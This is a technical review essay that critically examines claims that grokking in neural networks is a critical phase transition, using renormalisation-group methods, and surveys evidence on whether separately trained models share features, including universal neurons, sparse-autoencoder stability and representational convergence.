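The task is addition modulo 97, which works like addition on a clock with 97 hours. For example, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers, and the network trains on half of them. At first, a network often memorises these pairs. Its answers to the other pairs stay poor for a long time and then improve abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues described this effect in 2022 and called it grokking.

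*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, in which circuits that represent numbers as waves gradually form and eventually displace memorisation. In this explanation, the shift is driven by weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. They trained it 30 times, each time with a different seed and different training pairs. Every run reached 99% accuracy on the unseen pairs between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Average accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which they treat as the critical point.

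Chen and colleagues then match quantities in a magnet to quantities in training. The epoch stands for inverse temperature, weight decay for the magnetic field, and the total squared weight S for the magnetisation. The variances of S and of the loss across the 30 runs stand for the susceptibility and the heat capacity, which measure how strongly a magnet responds to changes in field and temperature, respectively. They acknowledge that training runs are not samples from thermal equilibrium. The "critical" weight decay of 15 is only the reference value they trained at, and they do not show that anything special happens there.

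### Putting the neurons in a line

Each neuron i has a "spin" s_i, the sum of the squares of all its incoming and outgoing weights. The coupling J_ij between neurons i and j comes from differentiating the loss twice, once by s_i and once by s_j. It measures how much a change in one neuron's size alters the effect of changing the other's. Chen and colleagues calculate it by scaling each neuron's activation up or down, which gives an exact formula:

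J_ij = (overlap of activations) × (overlap of output weights) / (2 n s_i s_j).

The first overlap is the sum, over all training pairs, of the product of the two neurons' activations. The second is the sum of the products of their output weights, and n is the number of target values. Two neurons are therefore strongly coupled if they are active on the same inputs and affect the same outputs.

To order the neurons, Chen and colleagues give each one a coordinate v_i and minimise Σ |J_ij| (v_i − v_j)², with the average of the coordinates fixed at zero and the sum of their squares at one. The solution is called the Fiedler vector. If the coupling is 3 between neurons A and B, 3 between B and C, and 1 between A and C, the Fiedler vector puts B in the middle. With 500 neurons, only the order of the coordinates matters, and the neurons become equally spaced sites on a chain.

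The resulting chain is only weakly local. The nearest 2.5% of pairs couple 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest 2.5%, whereas in the Ising chain only neighbours couple. A random ordering gives a flat profile, so the Fiedler order captures some structure. But applying the same ordering to an untrained network would be a better control, because it would show how much of the structure comes from learning. Weak locality is also a problem for the theory because one of the relations between the exponents assumes short-range interactions, as Chen and colleagues note in an appendix.

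### One merger and five exponents

The coarse-graining step merges sites 1 and 2, sites 3 and 4, and so on, leaving 250 blocks. Each block's spin is the average of its two neurons' spins. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons. Chen and colleagues then reduce the coupling matrix to two numbers: K₁, the average size of the coupling between neighbours on the chain, and K₂, the average size between sites two apart.

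They calculated K₁ and K₂ before and after one merger, at 13 epochs and five values of weight decay. A weighted linear fit to these 65 points gave

K₁′ = c₁ − 0.446 K₁ + 2.717 K₂

K₂′ = c₂ + 0.869 K₁ + 0.401 K₂.

The four coefficients form a matrix T with eigenvalues 1.571 and −1.616. Differences between points grow by these factors along two directions, which Chen and colleagues therefore call relevant. They label the first magnetic, because it lies closer to the direction in which weight decay moves the couplings, and the second thermal. Because the second eigenvalue is negative, thermal differences change sign at every step. Chen and colleagues attribute the sign change to the reduction to two couplings and use only the eigenvalue's magnitude.

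Since each merger halves the number of sites, they write the growth factors as 2^y, which gives y_h = 0.652 (magnetic) and y_t = 0.692 (thermal). Standard formulas for a one-dimensional system then give all five exponents:

α = 2 − 1/y_t, β = (1 − y_h)/y_t, γ = (2y_h − 1)/y_t, ν = 1/y_t, δ = y_h/(1 − y_h).

| Exponent | Direct measurement | Direct value | From T | From y = 0.672 alone (calculated) |
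|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | variance of the loss before epoch 145 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| β | change in average S after epoch 145 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| γ | variance of S after epoch 145 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| ν | spread of grokking times as the modulus grows | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| δ | S at epoch 145 as weight decay varies | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.048 |

The direct values come from separate fits, yet they nearly satisfy the relations that hold at a critical point. For instance, α + 2β + γ should equal 2, and the direct values give 2.12. This is some evidence for the critical description, but it does not test the merging procedure.

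### Calculations from the published matrix

The last column of the table shows that the five agreements are closer to one successful prediction than to five. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to its trace, −0.045, so they are nearly equal and opposite. Their product is −2.54, so each has a magnitude of about 1.59. Setting both y_t and y_h to log₂ 1.59, or 0.672, gives exponents that differ from the direct values by 2% to 12%. The average difference is 6.7%, compared with 5.9% for the full matrix.

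That one number depends on how the blocks are normalised. Chen and colleagues define a block's spin as the average of its neurons' spins. Raising it by one unit raises each neuron's spin by one unit, so they add the four couplings to get the total energy contribution. This reasoning is correct, but it works equally well if the block spin is the total, which would match the definition of S. Each neuron's spin would then rise by half a unit, and the block coupling would be the average of the four couplings. This divides T by four, so its eigenvalues become 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions become irrelevant. Dividing the total by √2, as in the central limit theorem, gives eigenvalues of 0.79 and −0.81, so both directions are still irrelevant.

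Physicists settle the normalisation by looking for a fixed point, since relevance describes departures from one. The appendix to *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* states this requirement, but the paper does not show that K₁′ and K₂′ equal K₁ and K₂ at the grokking centre, or report c₁ and c₂. Growing differences alone do not show that the centre is a fixed point, because a rule that multiplied every coupling by 1.6 would also make all differences grow, and its only fixed point would be zero.

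Scaling the couplings gives another reason to doubt that the centre could be a fixed point. Doubling every coupling J_ij leaves the Fiedler order unchanged and doubles K₁, K₂, K₁′ and K₂′. (Chen and colleagues use this property to ignore a constant factor of 9.) If K₁ and K₂ determine K₁′ and K₂′, as the method assumes, then any multiple of a fixed point would also be a fixed point, and T would have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 there. The published eigenvalues are far from 1. The spin chain avoids this problem because its rule for the new coupling is nonlinear, whereas merging neurons only adds existing couplings.

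The second line of the fit is also a problem, because K₂′ links blocks such as {1, 2} and {5, 6}, whose neurons are three to five sites apart. K₂′ doesn't depend on couplings between sites one or two apart, so changing only those couplings, with the order held fixed, would not change it. The coefficients 0.869 and 0.401 must therefore reflect how near and far couplings change together during training. If both coefficients were zero, one eigenvalue of T would be zero. To that extent, T describes the network's training rather than the effect of coarse-graining.

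### The choice of points and epochs

The fit weights the 65 points by their distance from the grokking centre, with widths of 2.833 epochs and 0.410 units of weight decay, which Chen and colleagues do not explain. The centre has weight 1, the two nearest epochs have weight 0.21 each, and the two nearest values of weight decay have weight 0.05 each. These five points have 97% of the total weight, and each line of the fit has three unknowns, so the exponents could change considerably with a wider window or a few different runs.

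The direct measurements also depend on windows that Chen and colleagues do not justify. They used epochs 107 to 133 for α, 180 to 256 for β and 153 to 171 for γ. Each window covers only about a threefold range of distances from the supposed critical point at epoch 145, which is a short range for establishing a power law. Every run had reached 99% accuracy by epoch 182, so nearly all of the window for β lies after grokking has finished. A susceptibility should peak at the critical point, although the peak is often shifted in finite systems. The variance of S peaks at epoch 118, 27 epochs before the supposed critical point.

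The measurement of ν, the exponent of the correlation length, has a different weakness. In this theory, the correlation length is a distance along the chain of neurons, so a direct test would change the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues instead kept 500 neurons and changed the modulus p, on the grounds that the answers lie on a circle with p positions. They found that the relative spread in grokking times between runs fell as p^(−1/ν), so doubling the modulus would reduce it by about 39%. In 350 further runs, the stretched accuracy curves for seven moduli overlapped best at ν = 1.50, and a similar test on grokking times gave 1.39. These results are good evidence of regular scaling with p, but connecting them to the chain requires assuming that the same scaling governs both, as Chen and colleagues state.

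### Grokking as a first-order transition

Critical exponents of this kind belong to continuous transitions. In an ordinary first-order transition, such as boiling, two phases coexist and the correlation length stays finite. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is a first-order transition.

The theory describes the probability distribution of a single neuron's weights in a network trained with random noise until its statistics settle. At high noise, the weights fluctuate around zero. As the noise falls, a second favoured state appears, in which the neuron specialises in part of the task. Over a range of noise levels, called the mixed phase, some neurons are in each state, like droplets of water in vapour. For addition modulo 401 with 1,000 neurons, the calculated mixed phase runs from a noise variance of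 0.227 down to 0.175, and the output error falls by about 30% over that range.

Rubin and colleagues use nearly the same network as Chen and colleagues, with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. But Rubin and colleagues vary the noise, the amount of data or the width, and look only at the settled state, so their results don't depend on the epoch. Their calculation for addition also uses every possible pair as training data, so no pairs are left to test generalisation. The two accounts may therefore describe different transitions in similar networks.

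Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by training 200 networks on a different task, learning a cubic polynomial of the input. The transition sharpened as they scaled up the networks, as the theory predicted. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while a Gaussian process would need about 500,000. The kernel theory removes weak modes early, and this result shows the risk of doing that.

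In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) also propose a first-order mechanism. They trained three-layer linear networks on synthetic data with two features to learn. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs. A network deliberately started in a state with only one feature learned took about 5,500, because random noise in training had to push it over a barrier in the loss. The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as it does for thermal escape over a barrier. The experiment shows that trapping can cause a grokking-like delay, but not that ordinary networks fall into such traps by themselves. Ersoy and Wiesner also report that another group looked for the barrier proposed by Rubin and colleagues, did not find one, and suggested slow,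 glass-like relaxation instead.

### Comparing systems of different sizes

A perfectly sharp transition requires an infinite system, so physicists use finite-size scaling: they compare finite systems of different sizes and check whether the change sharpens in a regular way as size increases. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a two-layer transformer that learns modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). Like Chen and colleagues, they used the modulus as the size, with primes from 53 to 397 and 50 seeds for each setting. At each size, they varied the fraction of pairs used for training.

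They measured how strongly the network's representations concentrate in their five largest directions of variation, then used the spread between seeds to calculate a ratio of moments similar to Binder's cumulant. If the transition is genuine, curves of this ratio for different sizes should cross at one point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, or 0.42 in a finer search. The peak variance between seeds also kept growing with the modulus, which is evidence against a smooth change that only looks steep.

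Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is continuous. At the two largest primes, the ratio became negative, which hints at a first-order transition, but the results for individual seeds did not separate into two groups. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, so they report no exponents and claim no universality class. The 1/ν of 0.71 that Chen and colleagues measured lies in this range, but the range is too wide for this to be strong evidence that the results agree.

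Verma varied weight decay instead. Small transformers learning addition modulo 97 grokked within a fixed length of training only when weight decay was at least about 0.016. The threshold was 0.051 for a fully connected network, 0.037 for an LSTM (an older design for sequences) and 0.014 for Mamba (a newer one). Thresholds can differ within a universality class, as they do for percolation on different lattices, so these differences are not evidence for or against a shared class. Verma also fitted an exponent of 0.757 to the transformer's grokking time. This exponent describes a different quantity from Chen and colleagues' ν, and Verma leaves the universality class open.

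The only direct comparison of an exponent across architectures found different values. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) connected a network's parameters in an artificial random graph and let the largest gradients spill over to their neighbours, which can set off avalanches. The largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. In fully connected networks learning XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs, D rose from 0.90 before the network learned the task to 1.20 after. There were no unseen examples, so this was a sudden improvement in learning rather than grokking in the usual sense.

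A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), found the opposite change in transformers learning addition modulo 59, where D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Transformers learning addition modulo 47 also crossed D = 1 from above. Both kinds of network pass through D = 1 and end up on opposite sides, which is inconsistent with Wang's interpretation of it as a critical state that attracts them. Random, uncorrelated gradients also give D = 1, so a crossing may just mean that the effect of gradient correlations on avalanches changed sign. The task changed along with the architecture, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

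### Phases produced by removing neurons

Finite-size scaling can also mislead when the range of sizes is small. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, removed random neurons from networks that classify handwritten digits, a procedure called dropout. They varied the fraction removed during training separately from the fraction removed during testing, and found three phases:

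- In "eumentia", the loss on test images falls as the training set grows.
- In "dementia", the network has learned, but it loses so many neurons at test time that more training data makes the loss worse.
- In "amentia", the network loses so many neurons during training that it cannot learn, and more data makes almost no difference.

With 10% dropout in training, the boundary between eumentia and dementia was at about 60% dropout in testing. Pan and colleagues used the size of the training set as the system size and fitted two kinds of transition to this boundary. The fit to an ordinary continuous transition gave an exponent ν of 8.1, and values from 8 to 11 at other training dropout rates, far above the usual values in physics. They prefer a transition like the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition of some two-dimensional magnets, where the correlation length grows faster than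 any power law. Their fits to this kind of transition mostly gave an exponent σ of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with ½ in the standard theory.

Neither description fits the data clearly better than the other. Across the training set sizes used, from 10,000 to 60,000 images, the ordinary formula with ν = 8.1 and the BKT formula with σ = 0.8 both stretch the horizontal axis by 25%. Pan and colleagues write that the BKT fits are better on average, but for the five dropout rates where they give both results, the average mismatch (reduced chi-squared) is 124 for BKT and 123 for the ordinary formula. A good fit has a value of about 1. The three phases are better established, since they appeared in all the networks tested, which had 50 to 200 neurons per layer and two to five hidden layers.

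### What the studies compared

| Study | Networks | Tasks | Compared between architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | one hidden layer, 500 squaring neurons | addition, seven moduli | nothing |
| Rubin and colleagues | one hidden layer, two activation functions | cubic polynomial; modular addition | kind of transition, with a different task for each |
| Ersoy and Wiesner | three-layer linear network | synthetic data with two features | no exponents |
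| Bi and colleagues | one two-layer transformer | modular addition, subtraction and multiplication | nothing |
| Verma | transformers, fully connected, LSTM, Mamba | modular arithmetic | thresholds |
| Wang | fully connected networks; transformers | XOR; modular addition | D, with a different task for each |
| Pan and colleagues | fully connected, various widths and depths | handwritten digits | phases, but not exponents |

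None of these studies found one set of critical exponents in different architectures trained on the same task. Even if one did, the exponents from merged neurons would not identify shared features. Rubin and colleagues point out that for a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor preserves the addition problem. Applying this multiplication to a trained network changes the frequencies of the waves it uses, but only rearranges the weights within each neuron. If we relabel the training pairs the same way, every s_i and J_ij stays the same. Two networks that represent numbers with different frequencies can therefore have the same couplings, blocks and exponents.

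## Which features separately trained models share

Critical exponents cannot show which frequencies a network uses, but a different RG argument implies that networks should all approach the same representation as their training data broadens and their depth increases. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, treat this process as an RG transformation and calculate its fixed point.

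### A fixed point for ever broader data

A hidden layer can be described by n binary units, ordered from the broadest feature to the finest. A unit is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. The "representation" is the probability of each pattern of ones and zeros across the dataset.

Suppose a network has learned about the animals of one planet and now has to cover many planets. With the same number of units, it must make room for a new broad distinction and give up a fine one, such as the difference between whales and dolphins. The RG step does this in three moves:

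1. Add a new broadest feature that is present half of the time, independently of all the others.
2. With probability α, reset the whole pattern to zeros, the "featureless" state.
3. Drop the finest feature.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues choose α so that the step preserves the entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a pattern. The third move is the coarse-graining. The first two are the rescaling, since they restore the number of features and the amount of information.

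For each value of the entropy there is one fixed point, and it has a simple form. Every step either puts a fresh coin toss at the front of the pattern or clears the pattern. If the last reset was k steps ago, the first k features are coin tosses and the rest are zero. The probability of a pattern therefore depends only on m, the position of its finest active feature. The hierarchical feature model (HFM) has the same property:

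h(s) = e^(−gm) / Z,

where m is 0 for the featureless state, g sets how quickly fine detail becomes rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fixed point is what remains of an HFM with infinitely many features when one keeps only the n broadest. With three features and g = 1, the HFM gives:

| Finest active feature | Patterns | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 54% | 54% |
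| 1st | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 010, 110 | 7.4% | 15% |
| 3rd | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 2.7% | 11% |

The rule guarantees that the fixed point does not depend on the data, because after n steps every original feature has dropped out and only coin tosses and zeros are left. This does not show whether real networks behave the same way.

To test it, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained stacks of ten Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits, then added letters, pictures of clothing and small photographs. They measured the KL divergence between the patterns in the deeper layers and the HFM. Because the units have no given order and the choice of which value counts as "present" is arbitrary, they first relabelled the values to make the most common pattern all zeros, then swapped units until the fit stopped improving. They also fitted g. The divergence generally fell in deeper layers and with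 broader data. But at a fixed depth, it first fell and then rose as the data broadened.

Autoencoders with 12 units in their narrowest layer gave a cleaner result. Averaged over six networks trained from scratch, the divergence from the fixed point fell as the networks became deeper and the training data broader. In the networks with six hidden layers trained on the broadest data, the ten most common patterns were also the ten most probable at the fixed point. However, the fit can choose among 479 million orderings of the 12 units. Fitting another simple distribution with the same freedom to reorder units would show how much of the agreement is specific to the HFM.

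Even a perfect fit to the HFM would not show what the features mean. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the code captures only how the data is organised, and that everything specific to the data is in the weights that turn a code back into an image. The first feature could separate letters from clothing in one network and thick strokes from thin ones in another. The researchers see their result as consistent with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different networks converge on one shared model of reality. But that hypothesis is about which inputs a network represents as similar, which the HFM fit does not test. Shuffling the codes among the images would leave the fit unchanged but destroy any match between two networks in which images they represent as similar.

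### Neurons with a partner in every seed

Comparing two models directly on the same inputs avoids this problem. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

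The best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate fairly well with almost anything. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which is approximately a rotation, and subtracted the resulting correlation. They called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is a convention. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in another model, Pythia-160M.

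The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, others responded to a particular letter, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up, reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% are still universal at later checkpoints, and that switching them off makes the model's predictions clearly worse.

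A test on single neurons can miss features that the models share. Suppose two networks both represent two independent properties, x and y, with equal variance. One has a neuron for each property, and the other has one neuron for (x + y)/√2 and one for (x − y)/√2. The two layers hold the same information, yet no neuron correlates with any neuron in the other network by more than 0.71. If each neuron in the second network mixed 100 properties equally, the best correlation would be about 0.1. The share of features that match could therefore be much higher than the 1.3% of neurons that do.

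The test can also match neurons that detect different features. For example, a neuron for French text and a neuron for accented letters might correlate strongly on a corpus in which most accented text is French.

### The same algorithm with different frequencies

In very small networks, researchers can work out the whole algorithm and compare it between networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did this in *A Toy Model of Universality* for networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock or carrying out one rearrangement of five objects after another.

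For addition modulo 113, the algorithm turns each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Doing the rotations for a and b one after the other gives the rotation for a + b. The network then scores each possible answer c by 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Other groups need larger matrices in place of rotations, but the steps are the same.

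Chughtai and colleagues checked their account most closely in a network that had learned the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two of the six non-trivial kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in its outputs, and removing the remaining 15% did not change the loss.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm across different groups and architectures. But networks varied in which matrices they used, how many they used and the order they learned them in, even when only the seed changed. For addition modulo 113 there are 56 possible frequencies, and two networks that each picked four at random would have none in common about 74% of the time. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the general principle recurs but the particular features vary, so someone who had studied one of these networks would know what kind of feature to look for in the next, but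 not which ones.

### Dictionaries that disagree about the same model

Nobody can work out the whole algorithm of a large language model, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Before using SAEs to compare two models, researchers need to know whether two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same directions.

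Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often do not learn the same features. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAE's random seed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, they matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each feature has one direction for reading it from the activations and another for writing it back. They counted a feature as shared if matching on each direction separately gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

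When two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on the same Pythia-160M activations from different random seeds, only 42% of the features passed the test for being shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no partner in any of the other eight SAEs. For a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. The SAEs being compared describe the same activations, so the language model contributes nothing to the disagreement. Even if two language models were identical copies of Pythia-160M, 58% of the features would fail this test when a separate SAE was trained on each copy.

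Many features without a match were easy to interpret, so a plausible description isn't a sign that a feature will recur. Larger dictionaries also shared less, perhaps partly because they split broad features into narrower ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the problem feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The outcome depended on the type of SAE:

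| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest activations) | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

Longer training reduced the unstable fraction only up to a point. In the main set-up it levelled off at about 8%.

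Together, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every SAE, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that subspace into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. In such cases the subspace is the right unit for comparing models, and a test that matches single directions will understate what they share.

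They also ran the same procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of its features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. Stability is therefore a better sign than interpretability that a feature was learned.

### One dictionary for several models

The disagreement between SAEs goes away if several models have to use the same dictionary. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same numbered features. During training, the models process the same text and jointly determine which features activate. Half of the time, a single randomly chosen model determines the active features for all four, so that the dictionary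 also works with each model alone.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as four separate SAEs. When each model chose its 128 features for a token independently, all four had an average of 59 in common. The typical correlation between two models' activations of the same feature was 0.785, which is 1.8 times the correlation from training separate SAEs and matching them afterwards.

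This test is weak because training rewards the agreement it measures. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this for two of their three criteria, the choice of features and the size of their activations. They did not train for the third, shared meaning, so the evidence on it is more informative. Descriptions that clearly fitted a feature in at least one model mostly fitted it in the others too, with an average clarity of 0.85 on a scale up to 1. However, only about 17% of descriptions clearly fitted a feature in even one model.

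A second check froze the dictionary and attached models that had not been used to build it. The added models' activations correlated with those of the original models about as strongly as the original models' activations did with one another. Good reconstruction alone would be weak evidence of shared features, because each added model gets its own encoder and decoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a design that translates every model's activations into a common space and then applies a single SAE. Any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, even when the pair included a model that the SAE was not trained on.

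Even when a feature was active on the same inputs in different models, its effect on their outputs could differ. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature's effect on the output, and these scores correlated by only 0.48 between models. They also trained the dictionary with three seeds and found nearly identical explained variance, but they do not report whether the three dictionaries contained the same features, which is the test that ordinary SAEs fail. The results show that one set of features can serve several models, though another set might serve them equally well.

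### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. To test this Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The two sets of neighbours overlapped more for better language models.

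Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs, so rotating either model's representation does not change the score. For the same reason, CKA does not identify any particular feature. Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the average CKA between language models with random weights was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained models.

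In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two further sources of inflation, width and depth. If two models assigned d independent random numbers to each of n inputs, their linear CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096, although the models have nothing in common. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The chance level for the overlap of ten neighbours is only about 1% and doesn't depend on width.

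To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which picture, recompute the best score many times, and treat the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as zero. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

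Two later papers disagree about whether the agreement is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The overlap between trees also grew with the models' ability, but this trend weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. They argue that models also share global structure, if one ignores exact distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree test mostly repeats the local one.

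Shi and colleagues also reopened the question of whether models converge on a common overall geometry, which Gröger and colleagues seemed to have settled. The shuffled baseline for the best pair of layers rises with a model's effective dimension, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA family, the subtraction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the CKA trend kept its sign.

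The level of detail at which models agree matters more for finding features. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million candidates instead of 1,024, and the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the ten nearest are all very similar to the query. The vision model's neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions that mention the same make of car.

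Shi and colleagues reply that this collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection. However, they also found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. So models of the same kind of input share fine structure, but vision and language models share only coarse structure with each other.

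The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Recent language models no longer show the rise in agreement that the 2024 results would predict on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, though the trend partly continues on two older benchmarks of language prediction.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence "already overwhelming", though it also notes that measures of it give inconsistent results. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence would not show what the representations are about, because models could converge on the same spurious correlation.

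### Whether an RG quantity predicts what recurs

No published work appears to have shown that an RG quantity predicts which features recur in separately trained models. Eigenvalue rank and relevance are the natural candidates, since each assigns a value to every mode or direction.

The closest evidence comes from Koepke and colleagues, who did not use the RG. They split the representations of ImageNet photographs and their captions into eigenmodes, kept only the strongest few, and compared the vision and language models by correlating their rankings of all pairwise distances. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with the top three modes and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model ordered the weaker modes consistently, so those modes were not noise.

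This looks like what the kernel theory would suggest, that models share strong modes but not weak ones. But when both models processed the same kind of input, agreement stayed high as weaker modes were added, so a low eigenvalue doesn't make a mode specific to one model. These modes also come from trained representations and are ranked only by variance, without coarse-graining or rescaling.

How often a feature is active is another simple predictor of whether it recurs, but the evidence is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable SAE features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features tended to recur and the rarest did not, but many features without a partner were more active than the shared ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons were active less often than others in the same layer. RG coarse-graining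 would add something only if it improved on predictions from these simple measures.

Renormalisation adds nothing to a ranking by variance in the kernel theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, because that theory orders modes by eigenvalue. The theory does, however, predict where the learnability boundary lies. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², four times as much data should double the number of learnable modes, which does not follow from a ranking by variance. One could test this by checking whether networks trained on separate samples of the data agree on twice as many modes when the samples are four times as large.

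The mutual-information rule of Koch-Janusz and Ringel could rank features differently than frequency does, because it favours those that give the most information about distant parts of the system. In text, the natural distance is the number of tokens between two positions. A feature for "the previous token was a comma" is active often but gives little information about the text 500 tokens later. A feature for "this is a legal contract" may be active less often but gives much more, so the rule would rank it above the comma feature.

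Shared features may tend to be more abstract, but the evidence is limited and mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 39% of descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. However, the universal neurons in GPT-2 include the comma neuron.

### An experiment that would test it

The five GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared would be enough for a first attempt:

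1. Train several SAEs on the same layer of each model and keep the features that reappear across the SAEs of that model. This removes the disagreement that comes from the SAEs. Where only a subspace reappears, treat the subspace as one unit.
2. Using one model alone, give each feature an RG score, such as the information it carries about text more than 500 tokens away. Fix the scores before looking at the other models.
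3. Check which features recur in the other four models. Their activation spaces have different axes, so the test should compare activations on the same text rather than directions.
4. Measure how often the score ranks a recurring feature above one that does not recur. A useless score would do so half of the time.
5. Do the same for a ranking by the variance each feature explains, a ranking by how often it is active, and a prediction that combines the two.

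The RG score would have to improve on the combined prediction in models that were not used to fit it. It should also work among features with similar variance and frequency, since it could otherwise succeed just because frequent features are easier to match. Repeating the procedure on untrained copies of the models would show how much of the recurrence comes from the architecture and the text.

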